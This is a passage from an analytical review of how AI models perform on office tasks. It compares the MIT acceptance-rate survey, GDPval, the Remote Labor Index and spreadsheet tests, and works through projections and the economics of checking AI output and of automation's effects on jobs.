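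So the 60% probably overstates how often a model would succeed if given the task as it arrives in an office. Better instructions than the survey's can raise the success rate, but this effect is smaller. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points by prompting it to check its work thoroughly, including the layout.

### The 700-word limit

The cap on length may have limited some answers. Mertens and colleagues report that 84% of answers were under 600 words, and conclude that the cap mostly did not constrain them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models were told the limit before they started writing. A model that would have written 2,000 words about a nine-month training programme might well write 550 when told to stay under 700. Lifting the cap for a sample of scenarios would have shown whether it affected the answers.

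If the cap hurt results, it probably hurt them most on long tasks. Without the cap, success would then fall even less with task length than the survey found, as the authors note, and their case for a rising tide would be stronger.

The cap also makes the job smaller. In the four-hour scenario about a late software project, the rater judged a few hundred words of text for 10–12 slides, while the project manager would have to produce the slides themselves, with charts that match the figures. Raters may well have adjusted their expectations to what fits on a page or two, and it is hard to say whether the cap raised or lowered the acceptance rate.

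### Discarded ratings and missed attention checks

Mertens and colleagues discarded 43% of their data and replaced it. Removing careless raters should improve the data, but filtering out so much could also shift the result. The researchers do not report the acceptance rate among the discarded ratings.

One of the study's rules excluded people who gave nearly the same score to everything. That removes careless raters, but also an honest rater who sees five correct restaurant checks and gives them all a 9. High scores were more common than low ones, so the rule probably removed more generous raters than harsh ones, which would have lowered the acceptance rate slightly.

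Of the 60,845 remaining ratings, 24,680 (41%) come from people who failed one attention check, the most the rules allowed. Mertens and colleagues fitted their success curve separately for this group and for the raters who failed none.

| | Failed no checks | Failed one check |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 36,165 | 24,680 |
| Acceptance rate for a task of median length | 60.2% | 60.7% |
| Slope with task length | −0.267 | −0.272 |
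| Increase in the odds of passing for a model one year newer | 51% | 40% |

The acceptance rates in the table come from the fitted curves and are almost identical. That is reassuring about the average, but two groups can have the same average even if one reads less carefully.

A better test is whether the raters can tell stronger answers from weaker ones. Newer models are generally better, and both the raters who had failed a check and those who hadn't gave them higher scores. Those who had failed saw less of a difference, and the gap between the two groups is larger than chance would easily explain. They seem somewhat worse at telling answers apart, so including them obscures differences between models more than it changes the 60% figure.

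### Answer order and task times

The researchers collected 12,640 ratings, 21% of the total, before they began randomising the order of the answers. A fixed order could affect the ratings if people score the fifth answer differently from the first, for example because they are tired or have earlier answers to compare it with.

On the fitted curves, the acceptance rate for a task of median length is 59% in the fixed-order data and 61% in the randomised data. Mertens and colleagues also estimated how much each position shifted the scores. When they corrected the early ratings and reapplied the pass mark, the overall curve hardly changed.

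Success fell faster with task length in the early data (a slope of −0.36) than in the later data (−0.24). Different tasks or raters could have caused some of this difference, since the researchers did not run the two versions side by side. Both slopes are still much flatter than the slope for METR's tasks.

Random errors in the raters' estimates of task times are a separate problem. They put some short tasks among the long ones and vice versa, which makes the curve look flatter than it is. To test how much this could matter, the researchers started with METR's steep slope and added increasingly large errors to the times until the slope flattened to the survey's −0.27. The typical estimate had to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which would put a one-hour task at eleven minutes or five and a half hours. The researchers consider errors of that size implausible but accept that smaller ones may have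 flattened the curve somewhat.

### GDPval and comparison with real professionals

OpenAI's GDPval test includes the human answers that the MIT survey lacks. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Two-thirds of the tasks come with at least one file to work from, and the finished work is typically a document, spreadsheet or set of slides.

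Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 of the tasks for their main results. Experts in the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For every task, a model produced three versions, and three graders judged each version.

The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, for example, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

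In the original test, published in October 2025, graders judged 47.6% of the work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the professional's. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties for GPT-5.2 Pro.

These scores set a stricter standard than acceptability, because usable work loses if the professional's version is better. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, the experts judged GPT-5's version better. In the remaining ratings, nearly half of the total, they found the work acceptable but weaker than the human version.

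GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, but by a rough estimate, about 82% of its work was usable. It lost at most 61% of the comparisons, and if 29% of the losing work was unfit for use, that is about 18% of all its work. The estimate assumes that the losing work the experts looked at was typical. It also counts work as usable if the expert thought it could be used, which is looser than the MIT requirement that a manager accept it without edits.

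In the MIT survey, raising the standard from minimally sufficient to average quality lowers the pass rate by only about 10 percentage points. Real professional work seems much harder for AI to match than the work the MIT raters imagined an average worker producing. Some of that difference is expected, because GDPval's professionals were considerably better than average.

### The Remote Labor Index and whole projects

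*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower rates. It measured how often an AI agent (a model that can use software and work through many steps) could complete an entire freelance project. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, ran the test.

Most of the 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already done, largely through the hiring platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Each has the brief, the files and the work a professional produced. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive one cost over $10,000.

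Three evaluators independently compared the agent's work on each project with the professional's, and the majority decided whether it passed. To pass, the agent's work had to satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's, and be something a reasonable client would accept as the commissioned work.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of how well they recognised good work, because nearly every project failed. Two people who each passed 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

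The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7% (one agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes) and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some deliverables had more than one problem.

Scores have risen a good deal since then. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update gave Claude Fable 5 a rate of 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for the same model. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, now lists Opus 5.5 first with 21.25%, or 51 projects, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 50.

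Part of the rise may come from better conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour for each project and little suitable software. In the July 2026 tests, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work before they submitted it. But better conditions cannot explain most of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even though the testers had already extended the time limit and added software.

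### Why "acceptable" gives such different rates

The comparison is fairest with the original results, because those cover models of about the same age across the three tests. All three included GPT-5.

| | MIT survey | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 12,078 scenarios | 220 tasks | 240 projects |
| Median time for a person | 2.75 hours | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| What the AI produces | Up to 700 words of text | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides | A whole project, often with video, audio or 3D files |
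| Who judges | Workers with at least six months' experience | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| What counts as success | A manager would accept it unedited | At least as good as a professional's work | At least as good as a professional's work, and a client would accept it |
| Original result | 60% (all 41 models) | 47.6% (best model) | 2.5% (best agent) |

Task length explains little of this. On the MIT survey's fitted curve, the acceptance rate for an 11.5-hour task is still about 56%. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that newer models did about as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. Models cannot yet do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finish some long coding and digital art jobs in minutes.

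The comparison with a professional matters more, and it helps explain why GDPval's rates are lower than one might expect from the MIT survey. But it cannot explain the gap between GPT-5's results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because both use it. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons in GDPval and completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

More careful judging doesn't seem to explain the difference either. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to reach a verdict, while GDPval's graders spent an hour or more. Many of the failures in the Remote Labor Index were easy to see, such as a file that would not open.

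The main reason seems to be the kind of output the AI has to produce. Brand and Burnham point out that the organisers chose projects whose results evaluators could inspect by eye or ear, so the index leans towards multimedia work. The MIT survey contains only text, and models were much weaker at multimedia work than at writing. The few index projects that agents completed included reports and simple data visualisations, along with some audio and image work.

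A whole project also gives an agent more chances to fail. One project in the index requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, and the client needs all six. If each piece independently had a 60% chance of being acceptable, the chance of all six being acceptable would be just under 5% (0.6⁶). The pieces are not actually independent, since a bad 3D model would spoil every animation. But an agent can still have a high success rate on separate pieces and a very low one on finished projects.

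The late software project from the MIT survey shows how this could affect ordinary office work. A survey rater would read the text for the slides and might give it an 8. A GDPval grader would open the presentation and compare it with one by an experienced project manager, and could fail it for its formatting even if the text was the same. In GDPval, 86% of GPT-5's PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors, and 64% still did after the researchers improved its instructions.

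## How acceptance rates changed with newer models

Newer models produce acceptable answers more often. Mertens and colleagues estimate from a fitted trend that, for a task that takes a person 90 minutes, the acceptance rate for frontier models rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 71% in the third quarter of 2025. The newest models in the survey came out in August 2025, so any estimate for the models of December 2026 is an extrapolation.

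The dates are the models' release dates. Raters scored old and new models in the same survey, so the improvement can't come from people becoming more lenient about AI over the years.

### The release-date equation

To estimate the trend, the researchers added the model's release date to their success curve and fitted it to the frontier models only. With the July coefficients, the equation is

$$\Pr(\text{score} \ge 7) = \Lambda(0.438 - 0.308 \log_{10} T + 0.411 R),$$

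where $T$ is the time a person would need in minutes and $R$ is the model's release date in years since January 2023. As before, $\Lambda$ turns log-odds into a probability.

For a 90-minute task, $\log_{10} T$ is 1.954, so the first two terms add up to −0.164. A model from mid-May 2024 has an $R$ of about 1.37, which adds 0.563. The log-odds are then 0.40, or a 60% chance of an acceptable answer. For a model from mid-August 2025, $R$ is about 2.62 and the chance is 71%.

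Each additional year multiplies the odds of passing by about 1.5. A pass rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 15 months of progress raises them to about 2.5 to 1.

The table applies the equation to three task lengths. Its last column continues the line 16 months past the newest model in the data.

| Time a person would need | 2024-Q2 | 2025-Q3 | December 2026 (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
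| 5 minutes | 69% | 79% | 86% |
| 90 minutes | 60% | 71% | 81% |
| 24 hours | 51% | 63% | 75% |

The gains between the first two columns are 8 to 10 percentage points a year, slightly larger for the long tasks. The equation keeps the slope with task length constant as models improve. The researchers tested this assumption in the April data by letting the slope change with release date, and the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

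The researchers define the frontier fairly generously. It includes three models for the second quarter of 2024 (GPT-4, Claude Opus 3 and Qwen 2 72B) and ten for the third quarter of 2025, among them lighter models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A stricter definition, which kept only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 for that last quarter, gave qualitatively similar results in April. But the trend is based on six quarters, a short period from which to project several years ahead.

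### Which scores became more common

A higher acceptance rate could mean that newer models write more answers that only just pass, or more good ones. The April version has separate curves for models from 2023–24 and from 2025 at each pass mark. The shares below come from subtracting those curves at 2.5 hours, that version's median task length. They cover all 41 models, not just the frontier ones.

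| Score | Models from 2023–24 | Models from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (superior quality) | 21% | 29% |
| 8 (average quality) | 23% | 25% |
| 7 (minimally sufficient) | 12% | 10% |
| 1 to 6 (needs edits or rework) | 44% | 37% |

From older to newer models, the share of failing answers fell by about 8 percentage points, and the share of superior answers rose by about 7 points. The share of answers that scored exactly 7 was, if anything, slightly smaller for the newer models. "Minimally sufficient" therefore describes the acceptable work of newer models even less well than that of older models.

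Model size explains only a little of the newer models' advantage. When the researchers also account for whether a model is large or small, the advantage in log-odds shrinks by about a fifth at the pass mark of 7 and by less at higher pass marks.

### Halving times and doubling times

Mertens and colleagues measure the pace of progress by how long the failure rate at a given task length takes to halve, and by how long models take to reach the same success rate on tasks twice as long. Progress is faster at higher standards by one measure and slower by the other.

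| July version | 7 or higher | 8 or higher | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate halves in | 2.2–2.8 years | 2.3–3.1 years | 3.2–4.5 years |
| Task length doubles in | 2.7 months | 2.4 months | 1.6 months |

The halving times are ranges because they depend on task length, which runs from five minutes to 24 hours. The researchers compare the failure rate of a model from December 2024 with that of a model one year newer, then calculate how long the rate would take to halve at that pace. For a 90-minute task, the failure rate falls from about 35% to 26%, so it would halve in about 2.4 years.

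The failure rate takes longest to halve for superior answers, but this does not mean that the share of superior answers is rising more slowly. "Failure" here means any score below 9, which describes most answers, and a high failure rate takes longer to halve when the success rate rises by the same number of percentage points. Raising a success rate from 65% to 75% removes 10 of every 35 failures, while raising it from 30% to 40% removes only 10 of every 70.

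The paper describes progress at the higher standards as "even faster", on the strength of the doubling times. These have the opposite problem, because they depend on the steepness of the curve as well as on how much the models improve. For the pass mark of 7, the calculation is

$$12 \times \log_{10} 2 \times \frac{0.308}{0.411} \approx 2.7 \text{ months}.$$

The numerator is how much the log-odds fall when a task becomes ten times longer, and the denominator is how much they rise each year. A flatter curve therefore gives a shorter doubling time, even if models improve no faster. With METR's slope of −1.08 and the same yearly improvement, the doubling time would be about 9.5 months instead of 2.7.

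The revision of the paper shows the same effect. The estimated doubling time fell from 3.8 months in the April version to 2.7 months in the revision. The estimate of yearly improvement rose from 0.369 to 0.411, which alone would have shortened the doubling time to 3.4 months. The rest of the drop came from the slope flattening from −0.387 to −0.308.

The curve for superior answers is also flatter, with a slope of −0.21 in the full data, compared with −0.27 for acceptable answers. A difference of that proportion would shorten the doubling time from 2.7 months to 2.1 even if superior answers improved no faster than acceptable ones. That accounts for about half of the gap between 2.7 and 1.6, and the other half seems to reflect faster improvement. The published halving and doubling times imply that the odds of a superior answer rose by roughly two-thirds a year, while the odds of an acceptable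 one rose by about half. So the odds of a superior answer did rise "even faster", but the doubling times exaggerate the difference.

### How long a task can models do half the time?

Setting the log-odds in the July equation to zero gives the task length at which frontier models succeed half the time. That length rises from about 30 hours for a frontier model from the second quarter of 2024 to about 1,400 hours, or roughly eight months of full-time work, for one from the third quarter of 2025. The survey has no tasks close to 1,400 hours long. Over the same 15 months, the acceptance rate for a 90-minute task rose by 11 percentage points.

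The April version gives a much lower figure for 2024, about three hours, but its regression coefficients put the 50% point for a model from mid-May 2024 at about 16 hours. The success rates behind these estimates are fairly close. For a three-hour task, they are 50% in the April text, 57% with the April coefficients and 58% with the July ones. The eight-point difference between the first and last of these rates is enough to move the 50% point from three hours to 30.

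Raising the standard changes the task length just as much. In April, frontier models from the second quarter of 2024 reached 50% at a task length of about three hours when the standard was a score of 7 or higher, but at only nine minutes when it was 8 or higher. They did not reach 50% for superior quality at any task length.

Mertens and colleagues describe their three-hour task length as substantially longer than the 8 to 15 minutes that METR's tests gave for models of the same period. The difference disappears at average quality, and Mertens and colleagues warn that the two kinds of task are hard to compare.

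The Center for AI Safety decided not to use task lengths for the Remote Labor Index because models do no worse on its longer projects.

### Projections for 2029 and 2030

In April, Mertens and colleagues projected that AI would complete most text-based tasks at minimally sufficient quality with success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029. The July version moved the date to 2030 and added the two higher standards.

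| Standard | April version, by 2029 | July version, by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or higher | 80–95% | 88–97% |
| 8 or higher | – | 85–96% |
| 9 | – | 78–91% |

The July forecast is higher than the April one mostly because it extends one year further. For a 2.75-hour task, the April equation gives 88% for a model from January 2029 and about 92% for one from January 2030. The July equation gives 93% for January 2030, so the new data added less than two percentage points.

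The curves for different standards start from different tasks, according to an appendix to the July version. Each projection starts from a success rate in 2024, and a task with a 50% success rate at the lowest pass mark is much longer than one with the same success rate at average quality. Because the three ranges in the table don't describe the same tasks, subtracting one row from another doesn't show that hardly any answers in 2030 will be merely sufficient.

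On a logistic curve, progress also slows at high success rates. The yearly gain is about 10 percentage points at a success rate of 50% but less than 4 points at 90%. Under the July equation, a 2.75-hour task would not reach 99% until late 2034. Mertens and colleagues conclude that widespread automation may still be some way off in work that tolerates few errors. They got similar projections with a different curve shape, but accept that other shapes could give quite different dates for very high success rates.

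Another reason to doubt the top of the range is that the equation assumes raters would accept nearly every answer from a good enough model, and raters make mistakes. If they misjudged one answer in six, they would accept only about 83% of answers from a perfect model. The real error rate for easy cases is probably lower. But measured acceptance could level off well below 97% even if the models kept improving, and nobody knows where because the survey included no human answers.

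The researchers call their projections an upper bound because they assume that models will keep improving at the recent pace. Developers have already increased the computing power used to train frontier models by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Improvements in algorithms may be slowing, and chips are approaching physical limits.

These are good reasons to expect a slowdown, but a projection that continues the past trend is not an upper limit. Scores on some other tests have risen much faster than the survey's trend. The best GDPval score rose from 47.6% to 74% between October 2025 and February 2026. That triples the odds in four months, which would take about two and a half years at the survey's rate. GDPval is a different test, and OpenAI, which built it, also made the model that scored 74%. Still, the only later evidence on similar work suggests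 faster progress, so it is hard to be confident that the projections are too high.

### Models since August 2025

The survey's newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now more than a year old. If the trend continued, a model from December 2026 would produce an acceptable answer to a 90-minute task about 81% of the time. The July version contains no ratings that could be used to check that figure, and tests of later models on office work measure success differently.

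One of these tests, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, reuses OpenAI's GDPval tasks. Models can browse the web and run commands on a computer, and blind comparisons between pairs of answers determine their ranking. In late November 2026, all top 15 entries had come out between July and November that year, so none of the models in the MIT survey was among them.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, ranked first with 1866, and Claude Opus 5, from July, ranked fifteenth with 1730. That 136-point gap is a big improvement for two months. On the usual Elo scale, it means the newer model's work would win about 69% of comparisons between the two. But the ratings only compare models with each other, so they don't measure how much of either model's work a manager would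 accept.

A later release date doesn't guarantee better office work. Claude Fable 5.2 came out two months after Opus 5.5 and scored slightly lower, at 1830, though the margins of error overlap. The MIT equation describes an average trend, and individual models can fall well above or below it.

Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Briefcase, a test with much larger assignments, in which each project lasts several weeks and includes thousands of files. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 highest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came next, about 85 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With that lead, Astra would win roughly 62% of comparisons between the two.

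The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has tested both the survey's models and later ones against the same human work, so it links them more directly. On Scale Labs' RLI leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two of the 240 projects and GPT-5 completed four. By July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had completed 20 and Claude Fable 5 about 38, though better working conditions may explain part of the rise.

Success rates on spreadsheets are still far below 81%. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 workplace requests written by professionals from 13 fields. Each request came with the complete workbook or data file, and an attempt passed only if it met every criterion on an expert's list. For example, if a request asked for all items of some kind, the answer had to include every one and nothing else. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate, at 38.3% of attempts,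 and the median configuration passed 19.3%.

The all-or-nothing rule explains much of this. The lists have about 11 criteria each, so a model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 38% of its attempts. A rater in the MIT survey could overlook a small omission or decide that a manager wouldn't mind it.

Garre and colleagues used an AI agent as the judge. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge was far too generous to newer models, although it ranked them in nearly the right order. The error in Garre and colleagues' results is probably smaller, because checking a spreadsheet against a list is easier than judging a 3D model. Still, the order of the models is likely to be more reliable than the exact percentages.

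## When acceptable work substitutes for a worker and when it assists

Mertens and colleagues treat an answer that needs no edits as one that could replace a worker's effort. But someone has to read the answer to know that it needs no edits. At a 60% acceptance rate, a firm that sends out answers without reading them also sends out the 40% that fail.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a task takes a worker 165 minutes by hand, which is the survey's median, and an AI model produces an acceptable answer 60% of the time. The worker spends some time making the request and checking the answer, and does the whole task by hand if the answer fails. If $r$ is the checking time, $t$ the time by hand and $p$ the acceptance rate, the average time per task is

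$$r + (1-p)\,t.$$

This is less than $t$ whenever $r$ is less than $p \times t$, which here is 99 minutes.

If checking takes 20 minutes, the average task takes 86 minutes of a worker's time, because 60 out of every 100 tasks take 20 minutes and the other 40 take 185. The AI is only assisting, since a worker still deals with every task. But 100 tasks now take 143 hours of work instead of 275, so the firm would need about 92% more tasks to keep the same people busy, and it may well cut hours instead.

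The saving shrinks if the firm wants better work. The table uses the survey's shares for all three pass marks.

| Standard | Acceptance rate | Longest check that still saves time | Average time with a 20-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or higher | 60% | 99 minutes | 86 minutes |
| 8 or higher | 49.7% | 82 minutes | 103 minutes |
| 9 | 27% | 45 minutes | 140 minutes |

These averages are somewhat pessimistic because a failed answer is rarely worthless. The average failing answer in the survey needed moderate edits. If fixing a failed answer took half as long as starting from scratch, the 86 minutes would fall to 53.

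Checking is a bigger obstacle for short tasks. On the survey's fitted curve, AI has about a 70% chance of giving an acceptable answer to a five-minute task such as the restaurant bill, so checking the answer has to take less than three and a half minutes to save time on average. To catch the calamari error, a waiter has to work out most of the bill again, and might as well do it by hand.

A worker could also ask the AI to try again until an answer passes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical model of how firms divide work between people and AI, assumes that workers do this. At a 60% success rate, it takes 1.67 attempts on average, or 33 minutes of checking. The break-even point is still 99 minutes, but the saving is much larger than when the worker redoes the failures by hand.

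This only works if each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If the model always fails at the same 40% of tasks, asking again doesn't help, but the firm could keep those tasks for its staff and eventually stop checking the rest. The AI would then substitute for the worker on 60 tasks out of 100, and the average would be 66 minutes. The survey cannot show which case is closer to the truth, because no model answered the same scenario twice.

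### Answers that nobody checks

A firm can skip the check if the extra loss from failures is smaller than the labour cost it saves. Suppose an hour of work costs the firm $40, so the task costs $110 by hand. For simplicity, suppose also that the AI costs almost nothing to run and that people never make mistakes. Sending out every answer unchecked saves $110 per task, but 40% of the answers are bad. The firm gains if a bad answer costs it less than $275 on average.

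People also make mistakes, so only the additional failures count against the AI. If 10% of the work done by hand also failed, the limit would rise to $367. The real human failure rate is unknown because the survey included no human answers.

The firm could also have the AI's answer checked instead of having the task done by hand. With a 20-minute check that catches every bad answer, the task costs about $57, so skipping the check saves only about $57. Skipping it is worthwhile only if a bad answer costs the firm less than about $143.

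The firm was already paying $110 for the task, so a good answer is presumably worth at least that much to it, and a useless one loses it at least that much. Leaving answers unchecked would then make sense only for tasks where a bad answer costs between $110 and $143. The range is wider in practice because many failing answers are still partly useful. But at a 60% acceptance rate, it is still worth checking most of the work a firm would pay for.

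An average can also hide a few very expensive failures. In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts' ratings suggest roughly 2% of GPT-5's work was catastrophically bad. At that rate, an average loss of about $6,000 per catastrophe would cancel the $110 saving, even if every other bad answer did no harm.

The firm's calculation also leaves out losses that fall on other people. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that unchecked AI can therefore be profitable for a firm and still do more harm than good. For example, a bad answer might do $500 of damage, of which the firm bears only $100. The firm would skip the check to save $57 per task, even though failures would do an average of $200 of damage per task. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that give firms a reason to check by making them pay for such losses.

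### How hard the answers are to check

Catalini and colleagues sort work by the cost of automating it and the cost of verifying the result. Their model gives four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive or impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

They point out that early commercial AI took off where people could check the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. They expect the Runaway Risk Zone to grow, because computing keeps making automation cheaper while checking still depends on human time and attention. MIT Sloan's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article on their paper, describes this happening in software, where AI systems write more code than reviewers can read line by line and companies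 often release it anyway.

The forecast of a widening gap depends heavily on the assumption that checking won't get much easier. That may be too pessimistic for some office work, because a firm can ask for answers in a form that is easier to check. For example, if the AI had to list names and hours in a hotel roster, a manager could check the rest periods within a few minutes. Ordinary payment software would be enough for the restaurant bill.

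A second AI model is a more doubtful checker. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI models tend to share blind spots, so one may approve another's mistakes. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge was far too lenient when evaluating freelance projects, although a model might judge a page of text much better.

Catalini and colleagues also worry that using AI for junior work could leave fewer people able to check that work later. People usually learn to spot a bad contract or a faulty analysis by first doing the routine work themselves. Firms that give this work to AI save money now, and no single firm has much reason to train juniors instead, since those it trains can leave for a competitor.

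### Tasks that depend on one another

The calculations so far treat each task separately, but an error in one task can ruin the work that follows. The economist Michael Kremer described this in 1993 with the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of each task together, so one very poor result spoils the whole product. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

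When the qualities of individual tasks multiply to give the quality of the whole, a weak AI contribution does more damage, but good human work on the remaining tasks is also more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor on how the remaining human steps become more valuable when automation makes other steps cheaper or more reliable.

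Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that when AI takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others. Suppose a report has four parts, and a worker does each at a quality of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall quality is 0.95⁴, or 0.81. If AI does one part at a quality of 0.85, the overall quality falls to 0.73. But if the worker uses the time saved to raise the other three parts to 0.99, it rises to 0.82, slightly better than before. AI work that is worse than the worker's own can therefore improve the report, if the firm lets the worker spend the saved time on the other parts.

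Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise when AI automates only part of a job. They also expect forecasts that simply add up the automatable tasks in each job to overstate how many workers AI will displace. Both results depend on tasks being complements, so that doing one well makes the others worth more. They would not hold for a clerk who answers a hundred unrelated emails a day.

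Within a single survey task, the O-ring pattern is surprisingly weak. If a task were a string of independent steps with equal chances of failure, doubling its length would square the success rate. A 60% rate for a 2.75-hour task would become 36% for a task twice as long, but the fitted curve gives 58%. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the curve may be this flat because longer tasks don't contain many more steps that depend on each other. The 700-word limit may also leave out some of the steps in long tasks, and success could fall much faster at a firm that had to carry them out.

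Demirer and colleagues use the links between tasks to define automation more strictly than Mertens and colleagues do. In their model, a person must check any step that AI does in isolation, so the step counts as assistance however good the answer is. AI works unsupervised only within a chain of consecutive steps, where a worker checks only the last result. A data scientist, for example, might have AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then check only the report. By this definition, every answer in the MIT survey would assist a worker unless the firm built it into a longer process.

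A chain can be worth using even when AI is bad at one of the steps. Demirer and colleagues give a three-step example, shown here in minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to request and check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, the first two are faster by hand and only the third is worth giving to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three, it succeeds only about 26% of the time (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), but each attempt takes four minutes to check. The worker needs about 3.9 attempts on average, or 15.6 minutes. It therefore makes sense to give AI even a step at which it usually fails, since stopping to do that step by hand would take longer than the repeated attempts.

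The result depends on whether a four-minute check of the final output can catch errors from all three steps. That seems optimistic for a report, where wrong data can produce a sensible-looking table. Demirer and colleagues note that checking could take longer for longer chains, but that chaining would still save time if the added checking took less time than doing the extra step separately.

Chains also mean that steady improvement in AI can change work suddenly. In the model, a slightly better AI often doesn't change how a firm organises its work until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and then several steps move to AI at once. Mertens and colleagues expect a rising tide of AI capability to give workers time to adjust, but their data measure what AI can do, and firms could still reorganise jobs suddenly.

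*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford, gives another reason for delay. Workers may keep doing some tasks that AI could do because the practice makes them better at related tasks that AI can't do. Automating the first few tasks in such a group then has little or no effect on output, while automating the rest has a larger effect. A teacher who marks essays, for instance, learns what to cover in the next lesson. Acceptable AI comments would save the teacher marking time, but the teacher would miss out on that knowledge.

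### Small savings and large displacement

If a firm's customers pay for more than the minimum, a merely acceptable presentation might keep a client but lose the next contract. The firm should count that loss as a cost even though no one sent the slides back. In the survey's ratings, only about one in six acceptable answers was merely acceptable, but the proportion could be much higher at a firm that charges for unusually good work.

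If the labour savings are only slightly larger than the losses from bad answers, the firm will still automate, but hardly anyone benefits. Suppose checking is too slow to be worthwhile and a bad answer costs $250. Using AI unchecked saves $110 in labour per task and loses $100 on average to bad answers. The firm gains $10 per task, and its workers lose two and three-quarter hours of paid work.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for automation that replaces workers without raising productivity much. Automation normally displaces people from the tasks it takes over, but it also lowers costs, which can help the economy grow and create demand for workers in other tasks. A so-so technology displaces workers but creates little of this new demand. Acemoglu gave MIT Sloan the example of Tesla's attempt to automate its California assembly plant completely,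 which caused delays and malfunctions. Elon Musk later admitted it was a mistake.

New kinds of work can make up for some of the losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, find that displacement in the United States sped up over the preceding three decades, especially in manufacturing. New tasks for workers appeared more slowly and productivity growth was weaker, so employment growth slowed.

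Whether AI is a so-so technology depends on how it compares with the work it replaces, which an acceptance rate does not measure. At the same 60% rate, AI that assists a worker, who spends 20 minutes checking its output, saves nearly half of the labour, a substantial productivity gain. Substituting AI for the worker, with no check, might save almost nothing after the losses, so a firm gains less by replacing its workers entirely.

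### Which tasks leave the job

A large saving on one task doesn't determine whether workers in that occupation do better or worse. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) gives the full argument behind Thompson's contrast between taxi drivers and proofreaders.

Their model assumes that everyone in an occupation has to do all of its remaining tasks. If automation removes the easier tasks, the job becomes more specialised and fewer people qualify for it, so wages rise and employment falls. If automation removes the tasks that needed the most training, more people can do what is left, so wages fall and employment rises.

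Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 American occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They measured expertise by the words in each description, on the theory that descriptions of expert tasks use more rare, field-specific words. Two kinds of clerk, whose routine work computers largely took over, illustrate the results.

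| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 |

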